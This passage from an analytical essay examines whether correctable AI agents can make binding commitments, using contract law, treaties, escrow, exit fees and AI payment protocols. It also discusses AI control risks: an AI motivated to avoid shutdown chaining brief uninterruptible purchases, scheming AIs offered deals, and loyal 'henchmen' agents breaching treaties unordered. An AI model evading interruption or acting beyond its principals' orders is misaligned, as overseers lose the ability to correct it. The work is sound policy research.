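| After the AI has ordered | Contract already made, so cancelling is a breach |

A properly correctable AI will rarely produce the case in the middle row, because it stops when told to. The bottom row is the one that matters for the sceptical argument. An override controls what the AI does next but cannot undo an existing contract.

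### Agents that a principal cannot dismiss

The manufacturer in the last section tried telling its AI on Monday to ignore a cancellation on Thursday. For human agents, it is settled law that the later order prevails, as it does with a correctable AI. Under section 3.10 of the Restatement, a principal can revoke an agent's authority "notwithstanding any agreement" between them. A principal who uses this power to break a contract is liable for the breach. Human principals have therefore long made promises that outsiders can rely on while keeping an almost unlimited power to stop their agents.

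The exceptions are narrow. Section 3.12 describes a "power given as security", which someone holds to protect a property right or secure the performance of a duty, for their own benefit or a third person's. A borrower might give a lender the power to sell pledged machinery if the loan goes unpaid. Unless the parties agree otherwise, the borrower cannot revoke this power, and it survives the borrower's loss of capacity. A holder who has the power for someone else's benefit cannot surrender it without that person's consent.

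Irrevocable proxies work similarly. They give someone the right to vote another person's shares, and the owner cannot withdraw that right at will. *Irrevocable Proxies* (DeMott, 2008) argues that such relationships are not agency, because a true principal can always end an agency, even after contracting not to. Delaware courts require stronger proof for an irrevocable proxy than for an ordinary one, partly because the owner gives up the oversight that comes with being able to end the arrangement.

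Suppose the manufacturer gave the supplier an irrevocable power to draw on a deposit, and an AI made the payments. The supplier would be safer, but when handling that deposit the AI would be working for the supplier, and the manufacturer could not correct it. The law allows this arrangement only by no longer treating the holder of the power as the principal's servant. This supports the sceptic's view that nobody can be both fully under a principal's control and immune to its orders.

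### An airline's chatbot

The best-known ruling on a company that wanted to avoid responsibility for its software is the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot said that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket date. Moffatt bought full-price flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back, then applied for a refund. The airline refused because its policy, explained on a page the chatbot had linked to in its answer, excluded claims made after travel.

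Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, which he called "a remarkable submission". He wrote that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. He awarded Moffatt C$650.88, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

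The ruling helps the supplier, but less than its fame suggests. Business Law Today notes that the ruling is not a court decision. Rivers also found negligent misrepresentation, a civil wrong, and did not enforce a contract. Damages for misrepresentation put people where they would have been if nobody had misled them. The supplier would therefore recover the 40 it spent on tooling but not its lost profit of 30. The manufacturer would then keep 30 after cancelling, the same as it would have earned by honouring the order, so it would have no financial reason to prefer either.

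Air Canada also relied on its contract terms but never produced them, so Rivers did not have to decide whether a clear disclaimer would have protected the airline. A manufacturer could try such a disclaimer and announce that its AI's orders are not binding, but suppliers who read the announcement would stop tooling up for those orders.

Singapore's Court of Appeal considered a contract between programs in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). Software on a cryptocurrency exchange had completed trades at about 250 times the market rate, and the operator reversed them the next day. A majority of the judges held that the reversal was a breach of contract because the operator's own terms gave it no right to undo the trades, even though it had the technical power to do so.

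Liability can be harder to assign when several companies are involved with one AI. Kolt describes this as a problem of "many hands", since one firm may design the system, another may offer it to customers and a third may use it. He quotes a warning that if principals are less liable for the wrongs of agents they control less, companies could escape liability by failing to control their AI. But a principal with an override can stop its AI at any moment, so it has difficulty claiming that the AI acted alone. Kolt would allocate liability according to who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to remedy it.

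Contract law simplifies the supplier's position. The manufacturer placed the order, so it must perform its side of the contract even if the developer withdraws the model halfway through. The supplier has to know whether the manufacturer can pay, but can leave any problems with the developer to the manufacturer.

### Reputation

Some businesses keep their software's promises without being sued. Desai and Riedl mention a company owner who used AI tools for customer service and honoured prices the tools had quoted by mistake. Schelling thought many agreements hold only because each side thinks the future opportunities that cheating would destroy are worth more than the immediate gain.

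The parts example shows how much future business this takes. Suppose that after each deal, the manufacturer and supplier have a probability *d* of getting the chance to make the same deal again. If the manufacturer cancels once, the supplier never deals with it again. Cancelling earns the manufacturer an extra 40 now but loses it future deals worth 30*d*/(1 − *d*) on average. It therefore honours the order if *d* is above 4/7, or about 57%, which happens to match the figure for the court. Cancelling would cost it even more if other customers and suppliers heard about the breach.

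However, the supplier has to rely on the manufacturer's reputation rather than the AI's, because thousands of companies may use the same model. A model with an excellent record of completing orders could be used by a manufacturer that overrides it whenever prices fall, so the supplier needs to know how often this manufacturer has cancelled. Reputation gives little protection when the principal is new or about to close, or when breaking one promise would earn it more than all its future business.

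### States and their signatures

States also make promises through representatives, and the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) sets out who can commit a state to a treaty. Under Article 7, heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers can do so by virtue of their office. Anyone else normally needs "full powers", a document in which the state names them as its representative, unless practice or circumstances show that the states involved meant to do without one. Under Article 8, an act by someone without authority has no legal effect unless the state later confirms it.

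An AI probably cannot hold full powers, because the Convention defines them as a document designating "a person or persons". This may not matter much, since an AI could negotiate the text of a treaty and a minister could sign it. Article 11 also lets states express consent by any means they agree on, so two governments could perhaps agree in advance that a message from a named system would count as consent. Nobody drafting the Convention in the 1960s had such a system in mind, and a cautious government would also ask for a minister's signature. In either case, the authority comes from human officials, and the state is bound to carry out the treaty.

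Article 27 binds states roughly as liability binds companies. Under it, a state cannot use its internal law to justify breaking a treaty. If a government orders its AI to exceed an agreed limit on weapons, it cannot defend itself by citing a domestic statute that requires the AI to obey.

Article 46 contains a narrow exception for consent that broke the state's own rules on who may make treaties. The breach must have been "manifest", meaning obvious to any state acting normally and in good faith, and must concern a rule of fundamental importance. Nigeria argued along these lines at the International Court of Justice, saying that a boundary declaration its head of state had signed with Cameroon in 1975 was invalid because Nigeria's Supreme Military Council had never approved it. The court rejected this in 2002, partly because a limit on a head of state's powers is not manifest unless the state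 has at least properly publicised it.

A similar rule applies to private instructions. Suppose a government authorises an envoy to accept a limit of 100 missiles, and the envoy accepts 80. Under Article 47, the government cannot escape the treaty because the envoy disobeyed, unless it told the other side about the restriction beforehand. A state that let an AI express its consent would presumably face the same rule. The other side could then rely on the AI's agreement without seeing its instructions, much as a supplier relies on apparent authority.

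### Where nothing holds the principal

The contract's value to the supplier depends on its chance of collecting. If that chance is 30%, the manufacturer expects to keep 49 by cancelling and gets 30 by honouring the order, so it cancels. The supplier expects to lose 19 even after suing, so it declines the order. The same thing happens if courts work well but the manufacturer orders through a subsidiary with so few assets that the supplier can recover only 25. Cancelling is then worth 45, still more than the 30 from honouring the order. A cautious supplier would ask for a guarantee from the parent company or payment in advance.

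Secret breaches are harder to deter. Suppose leaking the supplier's confidential design is worth 40 to the manufacturer, and the supplier has a one in ten chance of finding out. Damages would have to exceed 400 to deter the leak, but courts normally award only what the injured party lost. Reputation doesn't help either, since nobody thinks worse of a company for a breach they haven't heard about. Schelling's remedy was to base the agreement on something both sides can observe, even if it isn't what they care about. The manufacturer could promise not to sell any product using a similar design for two years, which the supplier can check by looking at the manufacturer's products.

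Legal promises are harder to enforce against states. Article 27 removes an excuse for breaking a treaty, but no court can force a powerful government to keep one, and the International Court of Justice can hear a dispute only if the states involved have accepted its jurisdiction. Many treaties also let a party leave after giving notice. A state deciding whether to dismantle weapons in return for a rival's promise may therefore get little assurance from the rival's legal duty to keep it. For this reason, some researchers propose AI systems that would refuse a government's order to breach a treaty.

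## The case for commitments that are small, short or breakable at a price

Allowing an AI to refuse a government's orders for the whole life of a treaty would be a large exception to correctability. Supporters of limited commitments look for much smaller exceptions, so that a faulty AI could do little harm while an exception lasts.

In *April 15, 2040*, a short story posted in May 2021 by the LessWrong contributor Nisan, an AI assistant explains that it can sign an agreement only by committing never to break it, even if its owner orders it to. A reader objected that the assistant would have to stop being corrigible to do this. Another commenter, apparently Nisan, shared the worry and suggested two ways to avoid most of it. One is to hold the resources in escrow, using a simple mechanism that nobody can override. The other is to let the AI resist interruption very briefly, while it carries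 out a single action such as a purchase.

### Locking up the money instead of the AI

Suppose the custom parts sell for 70 and the supplier's only cost is 40 for tooling, so it gains 30. Before the supplier spends anything, the manufacturer puts 70 into escrow. The escrow pays the supplier if a carrier confirms delivery or the manufacturer cancels, and refunds the manufacturer if the supplier misses an agreed date.

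The manufacturer can still stop, retrain or replace its purchasing AI whenever it likes, but it cannot recover the 70 by doing so. Cancelling is now worth 0 to the manufacturer, and honouring the order is worth 30. The supplier only has to check the balance and the conditions for release, so it doesn't have to trust the AI. If the manufacturer overrides its AI before depositing the money, the supplier sees that the account is empty and doesn't start tooling.

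An escrow mechanism that nobody can correct is less worrying than an AI that nobody can correct, because its few fixed rules are easy to inspect, it pursues no goals, and it can lose at most the 70 in the account.

Exporters have long used something similar. Under a letter of credit, the importer's bank promises to pay once the exporter presents certain documents, such as a receipt from the shipping company. The International Chamber of Commerce's standard rules require the bank to examine only the documents, not the goods, and nobody can cancel the letter without the exporter's consent.

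Simple rules can check a date or a signature, but not whether the parts fit. A dishonest supplier could ship a crate of scrap and collect the 70 when the carrier confirms delivery. A human inspector could open the crate, but then both sides would have to trust the inspector. Simple mechanisms also break. In November 2017 a user of the Ethereum blockchain deleted a piece of code that hundreds of digital wallets depended on. More than 500,000 ether, then worth about $150 million, became inaccessible. Only a change to Ethereum itself could have released the money, and its users never agreed to one.

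Escrow can also support promises that people make to AI. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* describes offering an AI a donation to a foundation that furthers its interests, in exchange for help in making later AI systems safe. Most of the donation would stay in escrow until people could judge in hindsight whether the AI had cooperated. The AI would therefore have something to rely on besides people's future goodwill.

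Nisan's other device suits what programmers call an atomic action, which either finishes or has no effect. If the AI buys a software licence, the money and the licence key could change hands together or not at all. An override that arrives halfway through takes effect a second later, when the purchase is complete. The principal can't take the key and stop the payment, and gives up only a second of control. This works well for simultaneous exchanges. It doesn't help the parts supplier, which needs a promise that lasts through the weeks it spends on tooling before it has anything to exchange.

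### A price for backing out

A bond can cover those weeks. The buyer deposits a sum *c*, which it forfeits if it fails to complete the order. Cancelling is then worth 70 − *c* and honouring the order is still worth 30, so the buyer gains by cancelling only if *c* is below 40. At exactly 40 the two options are worth the same, so a careful supplier would ask for a little more.

Now suppose the AI has a fault and has ordered parts in the wrong alloy, which would wreck the buyer's machines. Completing the order would cost the buyer 200, while overriding the AI and abandoning the order would cost *c*, so the buyer will override it if *c* is below 200. Any *c* from 40 to just under 200 therefore deters the buyer from backing out of a sound order and still lets the buyer stop a faulty one.

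| Penalty paid to the supplier | Buyer's result if it cancels a sound order (honouring gives 30) | Buyer's result if it stops the faulty order (completing gives −200) | Supplier's result after cancellation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 0 | −40 |
| 40 | 30 | −40 | 0 |
| 70 | 0 | −70 | 30 |
| 150 | −80 | −150 | 110 |
| 200 | −130 | −200 | 160 |

A penalty of 70 leaves the supplier with its full gain of 30 whatever the buyer does. If the penalty is higher, the supplier gains more if the buyer cancels than if the deal goes through, so it might feed the AI misleading specifications to provoke a cancellation. In the shutdown model of Soares and colleagues, too large a reward for shutting down gives the AI a similar reason to provoke its own shutdown. The buyer could offer a penalty above 70 without this danger if the excess went to somebody else, such as a charity.

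The penalty should apply to the unfilled order, not to the override. If the AI develops a fault unrelated to the parts, the buyer can switch it off and keep its deposit by having an employee finish the purchase. The buyer loses the deposit only when correcting the fault means giving up the deal.

Even so, a penalty of 70 discourages some useful corrections, because the buyer will put up with a bad order that costs it less than 70 to complete. The buyer can treat that loss as the cost of having suppliers believe it, but the order may also harm other people. If completing the order would cost the buyer 50 and pollute a river, costing people nearby 500, a buyer that considers only its own losses will let the order go ahead rather than pay 70.

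A penalty of 70 matches what a court would probably award for breach, but the supplier can collect a bond without suing. US courts generally refuse to enforce an agreed sum that is unreasonably large compared with the expected or actual loss, so they might well enforce 70 and reject 150.

### Exit fees between software agents

Computer scientists proposed such prices for automated negotiation decades ago. Sandholm and Lesser (2001), in *Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach*, analysed contracts that either party can leave at any time by paying its own preset fee to the other. The size of the fees determines how binding the contract is, from not at all when they are zero to almost unbreakable when they are very high.

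With an exit fee, the buyer pays the same amount whatever its reason for leaving, so nobody has to judge whether a fault in the AI was real. A contract could instead list every event that excuses a party from performing, but Sandholm and Lesser saw three problems with such lists. The parties often can't foresee all the relevant events, the number of combinations soon becomes unmanageable, and sometimes only one side can see what happened and has a reason to lie about it. Faults in an AI raise all three problems, since its owner may not anticipate them and outsiders may never see them.

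In one of their examples, the right to leave can make a deal possible. A customer needs a task done and a contractor can do it, but each may get a better offer elsewhere. The customer's best alternative price is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and the contractor's anything from 0 to 110. By waiting, the customer would pay 50 on average and the contractor would earn 55. No unbreakable contract can suit both, because the customer won't agree to pay more than 50 and the contractor won't accept less than 55.

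Sandholm and Lesser then set a price of 52.5, with an exit fee of 30 for the customer and 20 for the contractor. The contractor decides first, and leaves if it gets an offer above about 87. If it stays, the customer leaves only if it finds an alternative costing less than 22.5, because it also has to pay the fee of 30. On average the customer now pays about 45.8 and the contractor earns about 61.7, so both do better than they would by waiting.

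An offer of 72.5 would cover the contractor's price and its exit fee. The contractor holds out for 87 because, if it stays, the customer may still leave, and the contractor would then avoid its own fee and receive 30. Sandholm and Lesser warn that this kind of waiting can keep a contract in force when both sides would be better off ending it. Waiting could be dangerous with a faulty AI, because a buyer that has found a fault might leave the AI running for a few more days in the hope that the supplier cancels first. If the fee applies only to the unfilled order, the buyer can switch the AI off at once and decide about the order later.

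Exit fees could also give people time to check an AI's decisions. Sandholm and Lesser point out that an agent can bid using a rough estimate, do the careful calculation only if it wins, and withdraw if the result is bad. They mention that fees could rise over time, though they analyse fixed ones. A purchasing AI could place its order immediately, with a low exit fee for the first day, before the supplier has spent much. An employee could review the order that day and cancel it for the low fee if necessary. The fee could then rise towards 70 as the tooling progresses.

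Their results assume that both sides know the odds of each other's outside offers and that whoever leaves pays the fee. The first assumption matters for setting the fees well, but without the second the contract gives no protection.

### A central bank that the government can overrule

Governments face the supplier problem when they promise low inflation. Once workers and firms have agreed wages based on that promise, unexpected inflation can temporarily raise employment. People foresee this and ask for higher wages from the start, so the country gets the inflation without the extra jobs. One remedy is to hand monetary policy to a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the government does, but such a banker will do too little in a severe recession.

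The economist Susanne Lohmann published a model in 1992 in which the government can overrule the banker but incurs a penalty for doing so. In a simplified version, the government's loss from inflation is the square of the gap between the actual rate and the rate it currently wants. In an ordinary year the government wants 3% and the banker prefers 1%, so the gap is 2 points and the loss is 4. In a deep recession the government wants 6%, and if the banker still chose 1%, the loss would be 25.

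If the penalty for overruling the banker is 9, the government accepts the loss of 4 in an ordinary year and keeps its low-inflation promise. In the recession it would rather take the penalty of 9 than lose 25. The banker foresees this and raises inflation to 3%, which leaves a gap of 3 points and a loss of exactly 9, so the government has no reason to step in. Lohmann found that the best penalty for overruling the banker is above zero but low enough that the government could still do it. Similarly, the best penalty in the parts example lies between the buyer's temptation and the cost of a serious fault.

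Lohmann's banker recognises the recession and gives way just enough to avoid being overruled, so the government never incurs the penalty for overruling him. The comparison fails for a faulty AI, which may not recognise its own fault. The buyer then has to intervene and pay the penalty, and should expect to do so occasionally.

*The Optimal Degree of Discretion in Monetary Policy* (Athey, Atkeson and Kehoe, 2002) studies an authority that knows things about the economy that the public does not. Whoever designs its rules has to weigh the benefit of letting it use this knowledge against the temptation to create surprise inflation. Similarly, a buyer usually knows far more than its supplier about the condition of its AI. A fixed penalty lets the buyer act on what it knows without having to prove it.

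### How long a promise should last

A principal can also limit its risk by making the commitment short. Suppose serious faults appear in an AI at an average rate of one every 1,000 days, and nobody can override the AI during the commitment. The chance of at least one fault in *T* days is 1 − e^(−0.001*T*), which is about 3% for 30 days, 31% for a year, and less than one in a million for a purchase that takes a minute.

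The rate is invented, but whatever the rate, a fault is more likely in a longer commitment and also has longer to run before anyone can fix it. At the rate assumed here, a 30-day commitment contains on average 0.45 days during which a fault goes uncorrected, and a one-year commitment contains 59. The year is about 12 times as long but has more than 130 times as many faulty days. Twelve 30-day commitments in a row, with a chance to repair the AI after each, would contain only about 5 such days.

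Long promises are also harder to believe. Schaumburg and Tambalotti's *An Investigation of the Gains from Commitment in Monetary Policy* (2003) models an authority that is always tempted to break its promises and gives in with a constant probability. If a buyer has a 0.5% chance of giving in each day, its promise has an 86% chance of surviving 30 days. After about 112 days, the chance falls below the 57% that the supplier needs before it will pay for tooling.

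So a short promise is safer for the buyer and easier for the supplier to believe, but it still has to last until the supplier gets its money back. If the tooling takes 60 days and the promise covers 30, the buyer will be free to cancel before the tooling is finished, so the supplier will decline the order, just as it did when there was no promise.

Staged payments can shorten the time for which the supplier has to trust the buyer. If the tooling is divided into four 15-day stages, each costing the supplier 10, and the buyer pays 17.5 at the end of each, the supplier never has more than 10 in unpaid costs at risk. The chance of a serious fault is about 1.5% during one stage, compared with about 6% over the full 60 days.

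The buyer also loses its reason to cancel. Once the tooling is finished, it has paid 52.5 and owes a last instalment of 17.5. Taking the design to a cheaper factory would have been worth 70 to a buyer that had paid nothing, but it is now worth only 17.5, while paying the last instalment leaves the buyer with 30. If the buyer cancels earlier, it gets only half-made tools. The deal therefore goes through without a court, a bond or any limit on the override. If the buyer discovers a serious fault just after the second payment, it can stop the AI immediately and lose the 35 it has paid, while the supplier keeps a profit of 15.

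This depends on what the supplier hands over at each stage. If it had to deliver the finished design first, the buyer could take it and leave without paying. Schelling discussed the same method for two people who each promise a large gift to charity if the other gives too. By taking turns to give small amounts, each can test the other's good faith without risking much. Some exchanges can't be divided this way. For example, a company that reveals a trade secret can't take it back if the other side stops paying.

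### Notice periods

Many treaties let a state leave, but only after a delay. This works like a delayed override, since the state can still change course and the other parties have time to prepare.

| Treaty | Notice a state must give |
|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | 3 months, with a statement of the "extraordinary events" behind the decision |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | 6 months |
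| Anti-personnel mine ban convention (1997) | 6 months, extended if the state is at war when the period ends |
| North Atlantic Treaty (1949) | 1 year |
| Paris Agreement (2015) | 1 year, and no notice during a state's first 3 years under the agreement |

Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that has an implied right to leave a treaty with no withdrawal clause must give at least 12 months' notice.

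How well a notice period protects the other side depends on how long that side needs to respond. The United States gave notice under the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in December 2001 and left in June 2002. If a rival needs a year to rebuild weapons it has dismantled, six months' notice leaves it exposed for the other six. A supplier is similarly exposed if it needs longer than the notice period to finish tooling and get paid.

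States can also use up their notice in advance. North Korea announced in March 1993 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, then suspended its withdrawal a day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it announced its withdrawal again and claimed that it needed to give only one more day's notice. A treaty can prevent this by requiring a full new notice period whenever a state has suspended its withdrawal. But a notice period doesn't help against a state that stays in the treaty and cheats in secret.

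A six-month notice period need not keep a faulty AI running. If the delay applies to the obligation and not to the AI, officials can switch the AI off on the first day and carry out the treaty themselves until the period ends. A government that had handed all its inspection work to AI might no longer have enough trained staff to do this.

### Spending limits for AI agents

Developers are already building limits on time and scope into purchases by AI agents. Google led the development of the best-known example, a technical standard called the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2). AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* uses signed digital documents, called mandates, to authorize an AI agent to buy.

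If users want to approve a purchase themselves, they see the final basket and sign for it. If they want the agent to shop alone, they sign an "open" mandate that sets constraints, such as a price ceiling, and names the agent's cryptographic key so that no other agent can use the mandate. The agent chooses the goods, gets a signed offer from the merchant, and signs a "closed" mandate tied to that exact offer. The merchant checks the purchase against the user's constraints, and a credential provider checks the payment against them before releasing the payment details.

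AP2 treats the shopping agent as a potential attacker, so it requires the checks, and the screen on which the user signs, to run on ordinary deterministic software, not a language model. This is close to Nisan's idea of putting the rigid part of a commitment in a simple mechanism while the AI stays correctable. AP2 has one mandate for the purchase and another for the payment. According to its documentation, the Universal Commerce Protocol, a related shopping standard, uses the purchase mandate to protect the business and the payment mandate to protect the funds.

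The specification recommends that an open mandate expire as soon as the agent could reasonably have finished its task. In AP2's example for an earlier version, a shopper authorises an agent to buy "some cool red shoes in my size" from any merchant before a set time on a set day, provided the purchase is refundable. The right to a refund lets the shopper override the purchase for free. It protects the shopper from the agent's mistakes at the merchant's expense, which is reasonable for shoes but would be ruinous for custom tooling.

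Version 0.2 sets out no procedure in its main text for withdrawing an open mandate before it expires. *Agent Governance Protocol*, by the banking industry group BIAN, makes a related criticism of version 0.1, where removing an agent meant manually updating a list at every payment processor. BIAN is promoting its own control layer, so it has a reason to stress the gap. A user who needed to stop a payment quickly could presumably ask the credential provider to refuse it, but only before the provider released the payment details. After that, the user would need a refund.

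The lack of a quick way to revoke a mandate is a weakness for the user, and it does little for the parts supplier either. An open mandate only shows a merchant that the agent may buy. The user has promised nothing and can let it expire. The commitment begins when the agent signs the closed mandate and ends when the payment goes through, so AP2 mostly supports the very brief commitments in Nisan's reply. A supplier that needs 60 days would want a mandate that lasts that long and that the buyer can't withdraw, which goes against the advice to keep mandates short. There is also little practical experience with AP2. Lumar's *AP2*, a software company's guide to the standard, rated its adoption as "early pilots" in July 2026.

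### When limits fail

A penalty doesn't deter a buyer that can't pay it. Suppose the manufacturer can deposit only 30. It would then get 40 by cancelling and 30 by honouring the order, so the supplier declines. If the manufacturer can split the order in half, its temptation to cancel each half is only 20, and a deposit of 30 is enough. It could also pay a bank to guarantee the full penalty, but the bank will want security of its own. A new company with no assets may find that nobody accepts its AI's promises, even if it intends to keep them, while a richer competitor has no trouble.

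Small commitments can also add up to a large one. Suppose a purchasing AI has 1,000 open orders, each with a cancellation penalty of 70, and the company finds that the AI has made the same mistake in all of them, which will cost the company 50 per order. Cancelling the orders would cost 70,000 and letting them go ahead would cost 50,000, so the company lets them go ahead. Employees could correct one order by hand, but probably not 1,000 in a week. The principal therefore needs a limit on the total penalties outstanding as well as on each one.

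Very brief commitments add up in a different way. If an AI can resist interruption for one second during a purchase, and starts another purchase as soon as the last one ends, its principal may never find a moment to stop it. An AI with a reason to avoid shutdown could do this deliberately. To prevent this, separate software can check for a pending override before each purchase begins, so that the AI doesn't decide when it can be interrupted.

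AP2 has a rule against one form of accumulation. After presenting an open mandate, an agent may not present another until it has received a rejection. The rule is meant to stop the agent from approving several purchases on the same authority, but it relies on the shopping agent to comply, and the designers treat that agent as a potential attacker. The rule will restrain a faulty agent only if somebody else, most likely the credential provider, notices the second use.

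Competition may push companies towards larger commitments. A reader of Nisan's story asked whether escrow and brief commitments would be enough to keep an AI competitive. A supplier may prefer a buyer whose AI can commit that buyer for a year over one that offers a 15-day promise and a deposit. Staged payments and bonds reduce this disadvantage in ordinary trade, where people have used them with human agents for centuries.

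Such commitments help much less when the stakes have no money equivalent. A deposit can't compensate a state that disarms and then loses a war. The penalty also becomes harder to set. In the parts example, a penalty could deter backing out without deterring correction, because the fault cost 200 and backing out would have gained only 40. Suppose instead that a government would gain 500 by breaking a treaty, while a fault in the AI carrying out the treaty would cost it 200. A penalty below 200 lets the government fix the fault but doesn't stop it from cheating. A penalty of 500 stops the cheating, but the government would then rather live with the fault than pay. No single penalty does both, so the amount would have to depend on the reason for the override, and the government can't be the only one who decides what that reason was.

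## The case for giving the override to all parties or to an outside body

If the government can't be the only judge of its own reasons, somebody else has to decide whether an override repairs a fault or breaks a promise. The power to override could go to all the parties to the agreement together, or to a court. The AI could also apply a law or treaty itself and refuse orders that would break it. All three designs still let somebody correct the AI, but they divide that power differently.

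| Design | Who can stop the AI | Who can redirect it | Who can retrain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint-consent AI | All parties together | All parties together | All parties together |
| Treaty AI under a court | The court | The court | The court |
| Law-following or treaty-following AI | Its principal | Its principal, within the law or treaty | Its principal or developer, unless the law or treaty restricts this |

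### When every party must agree

A reader of Nisan's story suggested keeping the AI correctable but requiring every human party to the agreement to consent to any override. The reader thought correctability mattered mainly for fixing catastrophic errors, which all the parties would presumably want to fix.

Suppose the manufacturer and the supplier run the parts order through an AI that neither can override alone. Cancelling a sound order would earn the manufacturer 70 instead of 30, so it would pay the supplier up to 40 for its consent. The supplier would lose 40 instead of gaining 30, so it would want at least 70. No price suits both, so the order stands. If the AI has ordered the wrong alloy, completing the order would cost the manufacturer 200, so it would pay up to 200 to cancel. The supplier would still accept 70, so they can agree to cancel.

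A bond requires the parties to choose the penalty in advance, whereas joint consent lets them bargain once they know what has gone wrong. This helps with the treaty for which no single penalty worked. There, the government would gain 500 by cheating and lose 200 by leaving a fault alone. If the rival state would lose 600 from the cheating, the government wouldn't gain enough to compensate it for consenting. If the rival would lose only 20 from the repair, the government could compensate it and still benefit, so they can agree. But the rival has to know whether it is agreeing to cheating or to a repair.

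Bargaining also lets the supplier exploit the fault. It can demand 190 to cancel the order for the wrong alloy, because the manufacturer would lose more by refusing. While they argue, the AI keeps working on the order. People outside the agreement have no say, so an order that pollutes a river can go ahead, as it could with a bond.

Between rival states, a fault that harms one side may help the other. If an AI monitoring a ceasefire starts undercounting one army's troops, that army's government has a reason to refuse to let it be repaired. A larger group could decide by majority vote. Suppose five states share an AI, and each independently has a 90% chance of voting to stop it when it has a dangerous fault. All five will vote to stop it about 59% of the time, while at least three will do so about 99% of the time. However, three states could also vote to redirect the AI against the other two,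 and in an agreement between two parties, a majority vote still requires both to agree.

A simpler remedy for deadlock is to let any party stop the AI alone and require everyone's consent only to redirect or retrain it. One phone call would then be enough to stop an AI with a dangerous fault. But the manufacturer could also avoid a payment it owed by stopping the AI before the AI made the payment.

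### An AI that answers to a court

A commenter on Christiano's post worried about a "treaty AI" that enforces an agreement between two sides and takes orders from neither, and suggested letting a judiciary correct it. The judges could be slow and expensive, because the AI would handle daily enforcement and they would step in only when it went wrong.

A court may be too slow to stop a fast-moving fault, so the parties might want the right to pause the AI while the court considers the case. They could discourage misuse of that right by adapting a rule from the English courts. A party that wants an interim injunction (a temporary order made before trial) normally has to promise to compensate the other side if it turns out that the court should not have granted it. Under a similar rule, a manufacturer that paused the AI without good reason would have to compensate the supplier for the delay.

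The reply conceded that moving the override to a judiciary raises the same questions, since somebody has to set up the judiciary and the judges can break the promise too. This is less of a problem than it may seem, because the sceptical argument applies to an override whose holder gains by breaking the promise, and a judge gains nothing by cancelling a parts order unless somebody pays for it. The manufacturer would gain 40 from the cancellation, so it would offer a bribe of at most 40, and a decent salary and the fear of disgrace should be enough to make the judge refuse. A government with a war at stake could offer or threaten far more, so a court is least reliable in the disputes where the parties most need one.

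Governments can also disable a court without corrupting it. The World Trade Organization's Appellate Body hears appeals in trade disputes and needs three members for each case. The United States blocked new appointments, and by December 2019 the body had too few members to take new appeals. If this happened to a court in charge of a treaty AI, nobody could correct the AI. The AI's designers could make it shut down whenever the court couldn't sit, but then any government able to empty the court could end the treaty.

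A captured court would be more dangerous with a treaty AI than without one. Ordinary judges rely on officials to carry out their rulings, and those officials may refuse an outrageous one. An AI that the court could fully correct would obey. The parties could limit this danger by letting the court stop and restart the AI but requiring their consent as well as the court's before anyone retrains it.

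### An AI that refuses to break the law

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose AI agents that are loyal to their principals but refuse to break the law. They focus on agents that can do computer-based tasks as well as human experts, and consider the design especially important for agents that do the work of government officials. The design removes only the principal's power to give illegal orders.

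Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, identifies the central innovation as treating AI agents as legal actors without making them legal persons, so an agent would have legal duties but not a person's full rights. Supporters remain cautious about the idea, which O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, describe as a "plausibly desirable" form of technology.

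An early argument for such agents involves two companies, X and Y, that lead the development of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could do most of the intellectual work people do. They consider splitting the profits if both take certain minimum safety measures, so that neither has to race the other. X fears that Y will build an agent to maximise the value of Y's shares. That agent could create a second one that secretly earns money and sends it straight to Y's shareholders. Because the money would never pass through Y, X would have trouble claiming its share even if it found out. Y's agent might also corrupt the courts X would turn to.

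Law-following agents would refuse to do either, so X and Y could agree to use no other kind of advanced agent. A neutral inspector, sworn to secrecy, would check the agents and their development. The companies would also have to tell their agents to treat the agreement as binding on them, because a contract between X and Y may not bind the agents by itself. They would resolve any ambiguity in favour of tighter limits on the agents. In a dispute, neither company could use AI to its legal advantage unless the other had equal access to it. The argument's author expected the agreement would still have gaps, but X would have much better reason to sign it.

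The parts supplier would benefit less directly. Cancelling an order is a breach of contract but not usually a crime, so whether a law-following agent would refuse to cancel depends on which legal duties its designers included. Even an agent that would cancel should refuse to forge records or hide the manufacturer's money from a court. That refusal raises the supplier's chance of collecting damages, which must exceed 57% to deter the manufacturer from cancelling.

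Hobbes's objection applies again when the principal is a government, because a government that can change the law can also change what its law-following agents will agree to do. One commenter on Nisan's story worried about giving national legislatures this power, and about users who might deceive an AI about which country it was in. A treaty is a more stable guide because no single party can rewrite it.

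### Loyal agents and deniable breaches

*Treaty-Following AI*, an Institute for Law & AI article, adapts the idea to international agreements. A treaty-following agent generally obeys the state that deploys it but refuses to do anything that would violate a designated treaty. The article calls this an "AI-guiding treaty", a term that refers mainly to the text the agents follow but also to related institutions, such as a tribunal. States would join the treaty under the ordinary rules on consent. Their agents would have no legal duties of their own, and the text would serve as a technical limit on the goals and actions they accept.

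The article warns particularly about agents it calls "henchmen", which are so loyal that they breach a treaty whenever this helps their government, even without orders. After a cyberattack by such an agent, the government could deny having ordered it. The denial might be true, but other states would struggle to tell and might assume the government had ordered the attack. A government that intends to keep its treaties therefore has trouble proving it.

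Human officials can also break treaties without orders, but they may have moral objections or fear prosecution, foreign sanctions and the end of their careers. They may also tell a journalist what their colleagues are doing. A henchman agent has much less reason to hold back and may be better at hiding what it did. The article cites experiments in which delegating tasks to AI agents increased dishonesty, partly because people could get a machine to cheat without telling it exactly what to do. The machines also complied with requests to cheat far more often than human agents did.

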